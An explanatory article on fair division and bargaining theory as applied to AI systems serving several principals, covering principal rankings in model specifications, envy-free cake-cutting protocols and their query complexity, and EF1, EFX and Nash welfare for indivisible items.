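# Fair division and bargaining rules for AI systems that serve several principals

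## One AI system, several principals

Fair division and bargaining theory are related branches of mathematics and economics that study parties who want different things but can all gain from an agreement. Fair division concerns how to share something, such as a cake, an estate or a block of machine time, so that no party has grounds for complaint. Bargaining theory selects an outcome using only how well off each party could be with an agreement and would be without one. Both took their modern form around 1950, fair division through the work of the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus and bargaining theory through that of the American mathematician John Nash. Both are usually applied to people, firms and states, but the same problem arises for an AI system that works for several people at once, because whatever it does will suit some of them better than others.

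### Principals

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. The word comes from economics, where the employer is the principal and the employee is the agent. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for AI agents that work for different people, adds that the agent is accountable to its principal.

An AI system also deals with people who are not its principals. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, gives the example of a negotiation, where Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but does not represent their interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) considers a wider group, which includes the people a system affects as well as the companies and users who direct it.

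Three cases show how principals come into conflict.

*A shared compute budget.* Two research teams share a total of 90 hours on a computing cluster, and an AI scheduler that works for both teams decides whose jobs run. Only one team can use each hour.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario, built for testing models, in which a team assistant receives two requests at once and cannot fulfil both. The chief executive wants to halt the development of new models and have a company-wide announcement drafted. An engineer wants development to continue, with progress updates on a personal blog.

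*One model for a divided public.* A company trains a single model and releases it to millions of people who disagree about what it should refuse to do or how it should treat contested subjects. LaCroix notes that developers, users, regulators and affected groups often hold conflicting values, so a model can perform almost perfectly and be open to inspection while benefiting one group at the expense of the rest. The usual training methods do little to distinguish between the groups' preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, typically reduces everyone's preferences to one reward.

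### Ranking the principals

Developers of deployed models mostly deal with such conflicts by ranking the principals.

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and developers who build products on Claude) and users (the people who converse with it). Claude should trust them roughly in that order. If an operator's and a user's goals truly conflict, Claude should lean towards the operator. An operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them, for instance by having it deceive them in ways that harm them or keep them from help they urgently need. By default, Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, whatever the operator's instructions, so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic therefore calls the order "not a strict hierarchy". In fair division terms, users are guaranteed a minimum, and the operator's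 preferences take priority above it.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude comes close to compromising between an operator and a user. The operator has asked for replies in formal English only, and the user writes in French. The operator may have meant to require English, or may have wanted only formality and not thought of French speakers. If the context doesn't make clear which, Claude might reply formally in both languages. This works because a longer reply can satisfy both wishes, whereas competing demands on a compute budget can seldom both be met.

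OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version, which groups its guidance under five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. The section on one of these values, faithfulness to human intent, includes an updated "chain of command". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model resolves conflicts by comparing levels.

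Ranking the principals has practical advantages. It needs only an order, so nobody has to find out how much the chief executive wants the halt or how badly the engineer wants the blog. People can predict the result, and they know who is answerable for it. But ranking ignores how strongly each principal feels, so a higher-ranked principal's weak preference overrides a lower-ranked principal's strong one, unless a protection like those Anthropic gives users applies.

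The order does not resolve a conflict between parties of equal rank, such as two users of the same assistant. An operator can prevent some ties by giving one user more trust than another, as Anthropic allows, but this only helps if someone above both users is willing to choose between them. The two research teams may have no such superior, or their superior may want the scheduler to treat them alike.

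OpenAI has had a tie-break for instructions at the same level. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, explicit instructions took precedence over implicit ones, then later instructions over earlier ones. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice, so the tie-break may well survive, though the comparison does not establish that. Following the later instruction is sensible when one user changes their mind, but when two users disagree, it lets whoever spoke last decide, which gives each a reason to keep repeating their request.

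Enforcing rank more strictly makes the gap more visible. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) proposes software that surrounds a model and controls what it may do for each user. Its formula requires every action to satisfy the core goals of the highest-ranking users. If two users tie for the highest rank and their core goals clash, no action can satisfy both, so the formula permits no action at all.

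Qian and colleagues point out that when every agent in a system answers to one principal, that principal can end any dispute by decree, but independent principals have nobody who can do this. They must reach an agreement themselves, accept an arbiter, or follow a policy they agreed on beforehand. The paper's protocol is for several agents, each with its own principal, but the argument also applies to one agent that several principals share. A fair division or bargaining rule could serve as the policy agreed on beforehand.

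### Dividing a resource and making a joint decision

The available rules depend on what the principals disagree about. In the compute case, they are dividing a resource. Each team gets its own share, and how one team uses its hours doesn't matter to the other. In the other two cases, the principals are making a joint decision, and the outcome applies to everyone. The company either halts development or continues it. A model with one policy on a contested subject has that policy for everybody.

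The difference matters because some standards of fairness refer to shares. A split is envy-free if every principal values its own share at least as much as anyone else's. Principals dividing hours can apply that test by imagining a swap, but the chief executive and the engineer have no shares to swap. Bargaining rules use only the principals' levels of satisfaction, so they apply in both settings, though those levels can be much harder to find out for a joint decision.

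A joint decision can sometimes be turned into a division, and a good mediator will often try to do this. Qian and colleagues describe a family planning a five-day trip, where one member wants to camp and another wants a boutique hotel. If the family must choose one place to stay, this is a joint decision. If they can allocate each day separately, it becomes partly a division, with two nights camping and three in the hotel. Taking turns and drawing lots have the same effect. A decision to halt development is harder to divide, and a partial halt may be worse for both sides than either a full halt or none.

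### Utility and the feasible set

To compare outcomes, the theory assigns each outcome a utility for each principal, a number for how much that principal values it. When an outcome depends on chance, its utility is the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Call the teams sharing the compute budget A and B, and let x be the fraction of the 90 hours that goes to A, so that B gets 1 − x if no hours are wasted. A's utility is x, and B's is √(1 − x). Every hour is worth the same to A, which might have a long queue of equally useful simulations. B's early hours are worth much more than its late ones, perhaps because it learns most of what it needs to know from its first few experiments. The first 10 hours give B a third of its maximum utility, while the last 10 add less than 6 per cent of that maximum.

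These utilities make B more cautious than A about gambles. A is indifferent between 45 hours for certain and a coin toss for all 90. B is indifferent between the same coin toss and only 22.5 hours for certain, because a quarter of the budget has utility √0.25 = 0.5.

Both scales here run from 0 to 1 by convention. If A's utility were 10x, A would make exactly the same choices, including choices between gambles. Saying that B is "happier" than A at some split because 0.7 is more than 0.5 therefore requires a further assumption about how the two scales compare. Only some rules rely on such an assumption.

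The feasible set is the collection of all the pairs of utilities that A and B could get by agreeing. If A has utility a and B has utility b, A is using the fraction a of the budget and B the fraction b², so the feasible set contains every pair of non-negative numbers with a + b² ≤ 1. Some of its members are:

| Hours to A | Hours to B | Hours idle | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
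| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 80 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

The disagreement point is the pair of utilities that the principals get if they reach no agreement. In the example, the scheduler then runs no jobs, and both teams get zero. Gains are measured from this point, so it can matter as much as the feasible set. For an AI system it is often a design choice, since whoever configures the scheduler decides what it does in a deadlock. If the scheduler instead ran jobs in order of arrival, the team that submitted its jobs first would have much less to lose from a breakdown.

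### Why efficiency is not enough

A split is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative makes one principal better off without making another worse off. The split that leaves 10 hours idle is inefficient, because the scheduler could give those hours to A without making B worse off. Two principals probably have no reason to want an inefficient split, and most bargaining rules exclude such splits from the start.

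Efficiency excludes very little else. In the example, every split that uses all 90 hours is efficient, from x = 0 to x = 1, because one team can gain an hour only if the other loses one. This includes giving everything to A. An efficient split can also be worse for one team than an inefficient one. B would much rather have a split that gives each team 40 hours and leaves 10 idle than one that gives A 80 hours and B 10.

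A common next step is to give each principal a weight and maximise the weighted sum of utilities. Yang and colleagues formalise the problem of an assistant with several users this way, subject to constraints of authority and privacy. In their test with the chief executive, the weights follow rank. In another test, where an assistant schedules a meeting, all the participants have equal weight and the chosen time must suit everyone whose attendance is required. The formula does not determine the weights, and Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. In the compute example, changing the weights can move the best split from one end of the budget to the other, so how the hours are split depends on who sets the weights. Equal weights are not neutral either, since rescaling A's utility from x to 10x would tilt the sum towards A without changing what A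 wants.

### Two senses of "acceptable"

People who call a split acceptable may mean that no party does better by walking away. This is a test of stability, and economists call a split that passes it individually rational. Each principal's utility from the split must be at least its utility at the disagreement point. In the example, both teams get zero without agreement, so even a split of 89 hours to 1 passes, because B does better with one hour than with no agreement.

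They may instead mean that no party has a justified complaint. If the two teams paid equally for the cluster, B has an obvious complaint against a split of 89 hours to 1, even though it would take the one hour if it had to. People disagree about what makes a complaint justified. B might object that it would rather have A's share, that it got less than half of the budget by its own valuation, or that it got a smaller fraction of what it could have hoped for than A did. A split can answer one of these objections but not another.

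A fair split can still be unstable. Suppose that A could get 60 hours elsewhere. If both principals paid the same amount for the shared cluster, 45 hours each may still be fair, but A will leave. The scheduler's designers then have to decide whether to give A a larger share because of its outside option, or whether that would only reward A for being able to leave.

The stability test is less useful for the divided public. Users who dislike a model can often switch to another, but people affected by other people's use of it often don't have that option. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the system have the least opportunity to correct it. When people cannot leave, their staying is not evidence that the terms are good, and only the test of justified complaint can protect them.

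In the compute example, efficiency requires the scheduler to use all 90 hours, and stability requires only that neither team be worse off than it would be with nothing. Every x from 0 to 1 meets both conditions. The main rules of fair division and bargaining each narrow that range, but they give different results.

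## Envy-freeness and cutting a divisible resource

In the compute example, the only envy-free way to divide all 90 hours is 45 hours each. The hours are identical, so a team with fewer hours would prefer the other team's share. B's diminishing returns don't change this, because envy-freeness depends only on which share each team prefers, and B still prefers more hours to fewer.

Proportionality is an older and weaker standard, which Procaccia, in *Cake Cutting*, traces to Steinhaus's work in the 1940s. A split among n principals is proportional if each gets at least 1/n of the total by its own valuation. A needs 45 hours to reach half of its maximum utility and B needs 22.5, so any split of the full budget that gives A between 45 and 67.5 hours is proportional. Giving A 60 hours and B 30 meets the standard, even though B would prefer A's share.

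### Proportional but not envy-free

The usual model of a divisible resource is a cake with different toppings in different places, because people can disagree about which parts are best. The cake may stand for land, a stretch of time or computer memory. Mathematically, it is the interval from 0 to 1, and each party assigns a value to every piece of it. Two separate pieces together are worth the sum of their values, which excludes diminishing returns like B's. An hour's value may depend on when it falls, but not on how many hours the team already has.

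With additive values and only two parties, a split of the whole cake is proportional exactly when it is envy-free, since anyone who values their own piece at half or more must value the other at half or less. With three parties, someone can have a proportional share and still envy another. Gasarch (2026), in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, gives an example in which Alice values her own piece at 7/18 of the cake, Bob's at 1/18 and Carol's at 10/18. Alice has more than the third that proportionality requires, but she would rather have Carol's piece. An envy-free division of the whole cake is still always proportional, because if Alice values none of the three shares above her own, hers must be worth at least a third.

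Envy-freeness doesn't require comparing one party's satisfaction with another's. *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* (Hosseini, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that an envy-free split stays envy-free if all of one party's values are multiplied by the same number. The same change can break equitability, which requires all parties to get equal value from their shares. A scheduler that aims only to avoid envy can therefore ignore whether A's numbers run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10.

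### Cut-and-choose

To reach an envy-free split between two parties, Alice cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, Bob takes the one he prefers, and Alice keeps the other. Alice gets exactly half by her own valuation whichever piece Bob leaves, and Bob gets at least half by his. Quanta Magazine's *How to Cut Cake Fairly and Finally Eat It Too* (2016) finds this method in the book of Genesis, where Abraham divides the land and Lot chooses between Jordan and Canaan.

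Alice's guarantee doesn't depend on Bob's honesty. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016) notes that under any envy-free protocol, a party that answers truthfully will not envy anyone, even if the others misreport. This does not establish that answering truthfully gets a party the best share it could get.

When two parties have different preferences, each can get a share that it values at more than half of the total. Suppose that 45 of the cluster's hours fall by day and 45 by night, and ignore B's diminishing returns. A's researchers need to watch their jobs run, so a day hour is worth twice as much to A as a night hour. B moves large files over a network that is quiet at night, so a night hour is worth four times as much to B as a day hour.

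| Split | A's share of its total value | B's share of its total value |
|---|---|---|
| Each team gets half the day hours and half the night hours | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A gets all the day hours, B all the night hours | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Both splits are envy-free. In the second, A thinks B's share is worth a third of the total, and B thinks A's is worth a fifth. Each team still has 45 hours, so the whole gain comes from the teams' different preferences.

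Cut-and-choose may miss this gain, or give all of it to one team. If A cuts, it could put half the day hours and half the night hours in each piece, and each team would get half of its total value. A could also put 33¾ day hours in one piece and everything else in the other, since it values those pieces equally. B would take the second piece, worth 85 per cent of the total to B, and A would still get only half. A cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can do better by cutting unequally, but a wrong guess could leave the cutter with less than half.

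### Selfridge and Conway's protocol for three

Cut-and-choose does not extend to three parties in any obvious way. If Alice cuts the cake into three and both of the others want the same piece, one of them will be envious. Around 1960 the mathematicians John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a way round this. Gasarch, in *Envy-Free Discrete Protocols*, sets out the first phase as follows:

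1. Alice cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally.
2. Bob trims his favourite piece until it ties with his second favourite, and puts the trimmings aside. If his top two pieces already tie, he does nothing.
3. Carol takes the piece she likes best.
4. Bob takes the best piece left. If he trimmed a piece and Carol didn't take it, he must take that one.
5. Alice takes the remaining piece.

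Suppose Bob values Alice's three pieces at 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the cake. He trims the first down to 30 and puts aside the trimmings, worth 20. Carol chooses first, so she envies nobody. Bob has two favourites worth 30 each, and Carol can take only one of them, so one is left for him. Alice always gets an untrimmed piece, because either Carol or Bob has taken the trimmed one. To her it is worth a third of the cake, and no other piece is worth more.

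Repeating the same steps on the remaining trimmings could produce new trimmings, and so on without end. Alice's position relative to whoever took the trimmed piece prevents this. If Bob took it, his piece and the trimmings together make up one of the thirds Alice cut at the start, which she values equally, so she wouldn't envy him even if he got all of the trimmings.

Carol therefore cuts the trimmings into three parts that she values equally. Bob picks first, then Alice, and Carol takes the last part. Neither Bob nor Carol envies anyone's part, since Bob picks first and Carol values all three equally. Alice picks before Carol, so she doesn't envy her, and she doesn't mind what Bob takes. (If Carol took the trimmed piece in the first phase, she and Bob swap roles.) The procedure takes at most five cuts: two by Alice at the start, one by Bob, and two by Carol.

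### Domination

Alice's relation to Bob at the end of the first phase is now called domination. Suppose the parties have divided part of a cake without envy, and call the undivided rest the residue. Alice dominates Bob if she values her share at least as much as his share and the whole residue combined:

V(Alice's share) ≥ V(Bob's share) + V(residue),

where V is Alice's own valuation. Domination is permanent as long as the parties divide any further cake without envy. Alice's lead over Bob then cannot shrink, and the residue can only get smaller.

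*Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026) shows how domination reduces a problem to a smaller one. Suppose everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it. The outsiders can leave with what they have, because they will not envy the insiders however the residue is divided. The insiders then divide the residue among themselves by the same method. They did not envy the outsiders before and have only gained, so they still do not envy them. The hard part is creating enough domination to split the parties this way.

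In 1995 Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published the first envy-free protocol for any number of parties. In Gasarch's account of the four-person version, Alice cuts the cake into twelve pieces that she values equally, and the others write down whether they agree. If everyone agrees, each takes three. If Bob disagrees, a side procedure uses the disagreement to give him and Alice each a small piece that they strictly prefer to the other's. The four then repeatedly divide most of the remaining cake without envy, until what is left is worth less to Alice and to Bob than the amount by which each prefers their own small piece. Alice and Bob then dominate each other, meaning that neither would envy the other even if the other received everything left.

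The protocol then starts again on the residue. Four people form six pairs, so this happens at most six times. After that, everyone who thinks the pieces are unequal dominates everyone who thinks they are equal, and the second group shares all twelve pieces, which can be divided evenly among one, two, three or four people.

The protocol always ends, but its weakness is that nobody can say beforehand, from the number of people alone, how many repetitions it will take. Each repetition is guaranteed only to reduce the residue to four-fifths of its previous value. If Alice's lead over Bob is worth a millionth of the cake that remains, shrinking the residue below that lead could take 62 repetitions, and a lead of a trillionth could take 124. Leads can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of repetitions is enough for all preferences.

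### How many questions it takes

Researchers compare protocols by counting the queries they require. The Robertson-Webb model, named after Jack Robertson and William Webb, allows two kinds. In an evaluation query, a party reports how much it values a given interval. In a cut query, a party is given a starting point and an amount of value, and marks where the interval from that point reaches that amount. To divide a week in half for team A, a scheduler could ask how much A values the whole week, then ask A to mark where it would have half that value, which may not be the middle of the week. If each party values the whole cake at 1, cut-and-choose takes one query of each kind.

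Proportional division takes few queries in this model. In a method due to Shimon Even and Azaria Paz, the number grows in proportion to n log n for n parties. Each party marks the point that divides the cake in half by its own valuation. The protocol cuts at the median mark, those with marks to the left share the left part, the rest share the right part, and each group repeats the process. Each party gets at least 1/n of the cake by its own valuation, but it has no say in how the parties on the other side divide their part, so it may envy one of their pieces. To rule out envy, a protocol has to establish how every party compares its own share with every other share.

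In 2016, Aziz and Mackenzie found the first envy-free protocol for any number of parties in which the maximum number of queries depends only on the number of parties, n. Their bound was a tower of six n's, n raised to the power n raised to the power n and so on. In *An Answer to Fair Division's Most Enigmatic Question*, Procaccia (2020) observed that even for two parties, who would in practice use cut-and-choose, the number of digits in this bound is itself a number with almost 20,000 digits. The best lower bound, which Procaccia had proved in 2009, was only about n². Procaccia asked whether any envy-free protocol could also be computationally efficient, and it became common to describe exact envy-freeness as existing in theory but impossible for a large group to compute.

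That description is out of date. A 2023 manuscript by Sokolov lowered the bound to roughly n^(8n²), and the bound fell much further in the autumn of 2026.

In September, *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) reached a bound of 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n. Its protocol handles the small leads that had made Brams and Taylor's protocol unbounded. It first ensures that every lead is either small or large. If Alice's lead is small, meaning that she only slightly prefers her piece to another, the protocol adds a little cake to the other piece so that she is willing to take it instead, and uses the exchange to create a larger lead elsewhere. Large leads need only a moderate reduction of the residue.

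In October, *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gave the first polynomial bound, about n³⁰. Its protocol makes random choices, so the bound is on the average number of queries, but it holds for any preferences, and every split the protocol returns is exactly envy-free. In November, *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gave a bound of about n¹² for randomised protocols, covering both cake and chores.

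*A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) removed the need for randomness the same month. The most demanding step in earlier protocols was trimming pieces so that each party could take a different one without envy. Those protocols searched through the possible orders of parties and pieces, whose number grows faster than exponentially. Aziz tests all the candidate assignments of pieces against one shared table of answers. Each failed test eliminates at least half of the candidates, so even n! candidates need only about n log n rounds. Aziz verified the main theorem, which gives a bound of n⁷ log n, with the proof checker Lean. A variant lowers the bound to n⁶ log n.

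By early December, *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye and ten other contributors, 2026) had given a deterministic protocol that needs on the order of n³ queries and proved that no deterministic protocol can do better by more than a constant factor. The lower bound holds even when all the parties have almost the same tastes. According to Gasarch, the contributors used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and deliberately listed no human authors.

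For ten parties, n³ is 1,000, and for a hundred it is a million. The true counts also include a constant factor, but software that already holds each principal's valuations could easily answer that many queries. Query counts exclude the computation between queries, which could be slow even when there are few queries. Mackenzie and Suzuki also bounded this computation and showed that their protocol's total work is polynomial on average.

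Psomas remarks that few people in the field understand the 2016 protocol, an earlier version of which contained an error. In Psomas's view, the field needs a protocol people can follow more than a faster one. Psomas's own protocol takes more queries than Ye and Bai's, but its description and proof fit in a few pages. Language models produced the first versions of the proofs, and Psomas checked them line by line. An explanation that principals can check is worth some extra queries if they are to accept a split because of how a system reached it.

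The positive results also have a limit when the resource is partly a burden, as when an AI system has to divide a week of shifts and some parties want a given hour while others want to avoid it. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that for such mixtures, no finite bound on the expected number of queries holds for all possible preferences, even if the parties accept some kinds of approximation.

### One uninterrupted block each

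In all of these protocols, including the new ones that need far fewer cuts, a share may consist of many separate pieces. Brams told Quanta Magazine in 2016 that even a simpler version of Aziz and Mackenzie's protocol would be unlikely to have practical uses, because people would receive many tiny crumbs from different parts of the cake. On a computing cluster, this may not matter to teams that can pause and resume their jobs, but it could be a problem for a team that needs one uninterrupted run.

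If each party must get a single interval, an envy-free split always exists, for any number of parties. But Walter Stromquist proved in 2008 that for three or more parties, no protocol can always find an exact one in a finite number of queries. This is a stronger obstacle than a large bound on the number of queries.

Approximate answers are possible. A split is ε-envy-free if each party values any other share at most ε more than its own, where the whole cake is worth 1. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) shows that the number of queries needed depends sharply on the number of parties. With up to five parties, it grows at most with the square of the logarithm of 1/ε. With seven or more, it grows at least as fast as the cube root of 1/ε. The case of six is open. Reducing the tolerated envy from a thousandth to a billionth multiplies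 the upper bound for five parties by about nine and the lower bound for seven by a hundred.

For up to five parties, a scheduler with full descriptions of everyone's preferences can find a near-envy-free split in polynomial time by inspecting the descriptions directly instead of asking questions. For seven or more, Mackenzie and Suzuki show that a fast general method would also yield fast methods for several well-known problems that have no known fast solution. For any fixed number of parties, a brute-force search needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the amount of envy allowed, so the search may be practical at a tolerance of one per cent but not at one millionth.

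All of this assumes that the resource can be cut at any point. If the cluster rents out whole machines or the jobs come in fixed blocks, an envy-free split may not exist, and weaker standards such as EF1 and EFX have to replace envy-freeness.

### What the test leaves out

Envy-freeness rules out no options in a joint decision, because the parties have no separate shares to swap. If they must choose a single policy for a model, every policy is envy-free, including one that almost everyone dislikes. Envy-freeness is also an incomplete test when one party cares what another does with its share. If A and B are competitors, B may not want A's share for itself but still be worse off because A has it.

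Envy-freeness also ignores need and contribution. The envy-free split is still 45 hours each if A paid for two-thirds of the cluster, or if B's project is more urgent. Urgency would multiply the value of every hour to B by the same factor, and envy-freeness doesn't depend on the scale of each team's values. For the same reason, the scheduler doesn't have to compare the two teams' satisfaction, but without that comparison it can't favour the team that needs the hours more. Nautilus' *All Is Not Fair in Cake-Cutting and Math* discusses whether parents should leave more to a child who is deep in debt or give each child an equal share, and concludes that mathematics can't decide this for them.

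An envy-free split can also be inefficient. Aziz notes that giving everyone nothing is envy-free. Giving each team 40 hours and leaving 10 idle is envy-free too. A protocol that must divide the whole resource prevents this waste, but it still allows the split in which each team gets half the day hours and half the night hours, even though both would prefer to trade.

### Equal budgets and a market

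Economists answer this last objection by letting the parties trade from equal starting positions. The result is called competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. *(Almost Full) EFX Exists for Four Agents (and Beyond)* (2021) credits the idea to Hal Varian, who in 1974 proposed giving everyone the same budget and finding prices at which each party gets its favourite affordable bundle and nothing is left over. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) describes it as giving everyone an equal share of all goods and then letting them trade.

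In the day and night example, suppose each team has 45 tokens and every hour costs one token. A spends all its tokens on day hours, and B spends all its tokens on night hours. Every hour is sold, and each team has the best share it can afford. The prices depend on demand. If B, like A, valued day hours twice as much as night hours, both teams would want only day hours at these prices. A day hour would then have to cost twice as much as a night hour, and each team would get half of its total value.

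Neither team can envy the other in equilibrium, because each had enough tokens to buy the other's share and chose not to.

To show that this split is efficient, suppose another split were better for A and no worse for B. A's new share must cost more than 45 tokens, or A would have bought it already. B's must cost at least 45, or B could have bought it and had tokens left for more hours. Together the two shares would cost more than 90 tokens, but all the hours cost exactly 90, so no such split exists.

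This argument holds only if every hour is worth something to both teams. If night hours were worthless to A, A might still spend spare tokens on them and keep them from B. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (2015) shows that the simplest definition of the equilibrium permits inefficient splits of a cake, and gives a stricter definition that excludes them.

When the hours are identical, they all have the same price, so parties with equal budgets get 45 hours each. B's diminishing returns don't affect this split, though some bargaining rules do take them into account. According to *Fair and Efficient Cake Division with Connected Pieces* (2019), Varian showed that when values are additive and each good is uniform, some split is envy-free and also maximises Nash welfare, the product of the parties' utilities. Without additive values, maximising Nash welfare can leave one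 party envious.

This kind of market requires more information than cut-and-choose because the right prices depend on how much everyone values each part of the resource. It also assumes equal budgets. If A paid for two-thirds of the cluster, the scheduler could give A 60 tokens and B 30, and the outcome would still be efficient. But B could no longer buy A's share, so the market would no longer guarantee envy-freeness, and someone would have to justify the unequal budgets on other grounds.

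## Envy-freeness when items cannot be cut

An envy-free split always exists when the parties can cut a resource anywhere, but may not exist when items must stay whole. If two teams need the only machine with enough memory for their jobs, the team that doesn't get it will envy the other. The same problem arises with the last time slot before a deadline, or a tedious task that somebody has to do.

Suppose the cluster consists of three machines, and each machine goes to one team for the whole week. Team A values them at 7, 2 and 1, and team B values them at 6, 2 and 2. Values are additive, so a share is worth the sum of its machines' values. If B gets machine 1, A can get at most the other two, which are worth 3 to A, less than the 7 it assigns to machine 1. If A gets machine 1, B's share is worth at most 4 to B, which values machine 1 at 6. Every allocation therefore leaves at least one team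 envious. A coin toss for machine 1 would give both teams the same chance of getting it, but the loser would still envy the winner.

### EF1 and EFX

Researchers have responded by tolerating a limited amount of envy. An allocation is envy-free up to one item (EF1) if, whenever one party envies another, the envy would vanish after the removal of some item from the envied share. It is envy-free up to any item (EFX) if the envy would vanish whichever item was removed. In symbols, with Xᵢ for party i's share and Vᵢ for its valuation, both require

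Vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Xⱼ without g)

for every pair of parties i and j. EF1 requires this for at least one item g in Xⱼ, and EFX for every g in Xⱼ. Nobody actually loses an item, since the removal is only a way to measure envy.

| A's machines | B's machines | A's value | B's value | Product | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 7 | 4 | 28 | EFX |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 18 | EF1 only |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | EFX |
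| 1, 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | EF1 only |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | EF1 only |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 | Neither |

(Giving all three machines to one team meets neither standard, and the product is zero.)

In the first row, B envies A, but A has only one machine, and without it A would have nothing for B to envy. In the second row, B values A's share at 8 and its own at 2. Without machine 1, A's share would be worth 2 to B, so the allocation is EF1. Without machine 2, A's share would still be worth 6 to B, so the allocation is not EFX.

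The second row also shows how weak EF1 can be. EF1 disregards the most valuable item in the envied share, which may be the whole reason for the envy. EFX is much more demanding. *A Counterexample to EFX* (Akrami, Mayorov and colleagues, 2026) describes an heir whose brother gets a house, a car and a toothbrush. Under EFX, removing only the toothbrush must eliminate the heir's envy.

### Taking turns and trading along cycles

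The simplest way to reach EF1 with additive values is for the parties to take turns picking their favourite remaining item. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works by dividing the picks into phases that each start when one party, Alice, picks. She picks first in every phase, so she likes her item at least as much as anything another party takes before her next turn. Only items taken before her first pick can make her envious, and each of the others has at most one of those.

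If A picks first in the machine example, it takes machine 1. B is indifferent between the other two and might take machine 2, which leaves machine 3 for A. This allocation is EF1, but it wastes value, because swapping machines 2 and 3 would make A better off and B no worse off. Turn-taking can miss larger trades too, such as one good machine for several mediocre ones.

Reversing the picking order in every second round, as some sports drafts do, helps a little. In *First In, Last Out*, Anholcer, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) study drafts in which each party gives its favourite of m items m points, the next m − 1, and so on. With five or more parties, the longest order of picks that guarantees EFX for all possible rankings gives each party only two picks. In longer drafts, the number of items that may have to be removed to eliminate envy grows with the square root of the number of rounds.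 For ten parties and fifty rounds, it is about nine, with or without the reversals.

Turn-taking relies on additive values. *EFX Exists for Three Agents* (Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn, 2020) credits Lipton and colleagues with a more general method, which only requires that extra items never make a share worse. It hands out items one at a time, always to a party that nobody envies. If everyone is envied by someone, there must be a cycle, such as Alice envying Bob, Bob envying Carol and Carol envying Alice. Each of them then takes the share they envy, which makes all three better off. The method repeats this until there is a party that nobody envies, and gives that party the next item. Removing that item would end any envy towards them, so the allocation stays EF1. The method runs in polynomial time, but it doesn't guarantee an efficient result.

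### Maximising the product

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, with additive values, any allocation that maximises Nash welfare is both EF1 and Pareto efficient. In the machine example, Nash welfare reaches its maximum of 28 when A gets machine 1 and B gets the other two.

Efficiency follows at once when the maximum is above zero, because an allocation that made one party better off and nobody worse off would have a larger product. For EF1, suppose that A would still envy B after the removal of any single item from B's share. Let a be A's value for its own share, b be B's value for its own share, and c be A's value for B's share. Among the items in B's share that A values, choose the one that costs B least for each unit of value it gives A, and call it g. Its ratio V_B(g)/V_A(g) is at most b/c, the ratio for B's share as a whole. Since A's envy survives the removal of g, a + V_A(g) is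 less than c. Multiplying the two inequalities gives

V_B(g) × (a + V_A(g)) / V_A(g) < b,

which rearranges to

(a + V_A(g)) × (b − V_B(g)) > a × b.

Moving g from B to A would therefore increase the product, so the original allocation did not maximize it. In the last row of the table, for example, A has only machine 3 and still envies B whichever of B's machines is removed. Machine 1 has the lower ratio, 6/7, and moving it to A raises the product from 8 to 16.

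If there are fewer machines than teams, at least one team gets nothing, so the product is zero for every allocation. The rule then gives something to as many teams as possible and maximises the product among them.

Maximising the sum of values does not guarantee EF1. If A values every machine slightly more than B does, giving A all three produces the largest sum. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) considers all rules that choose an allocation by maximising some function of the parties' utilities. Only the product guarantees EF1, or even the weaker standard in which envy vanishes after the removal of k items, for any fixed k. The result allows values to be any non-negative numbers. If they must be whole numbers, at least one other rule also guarantees EF1. Nash's own argument for the product starts from axioms about bargaining and doesn't involve envy.

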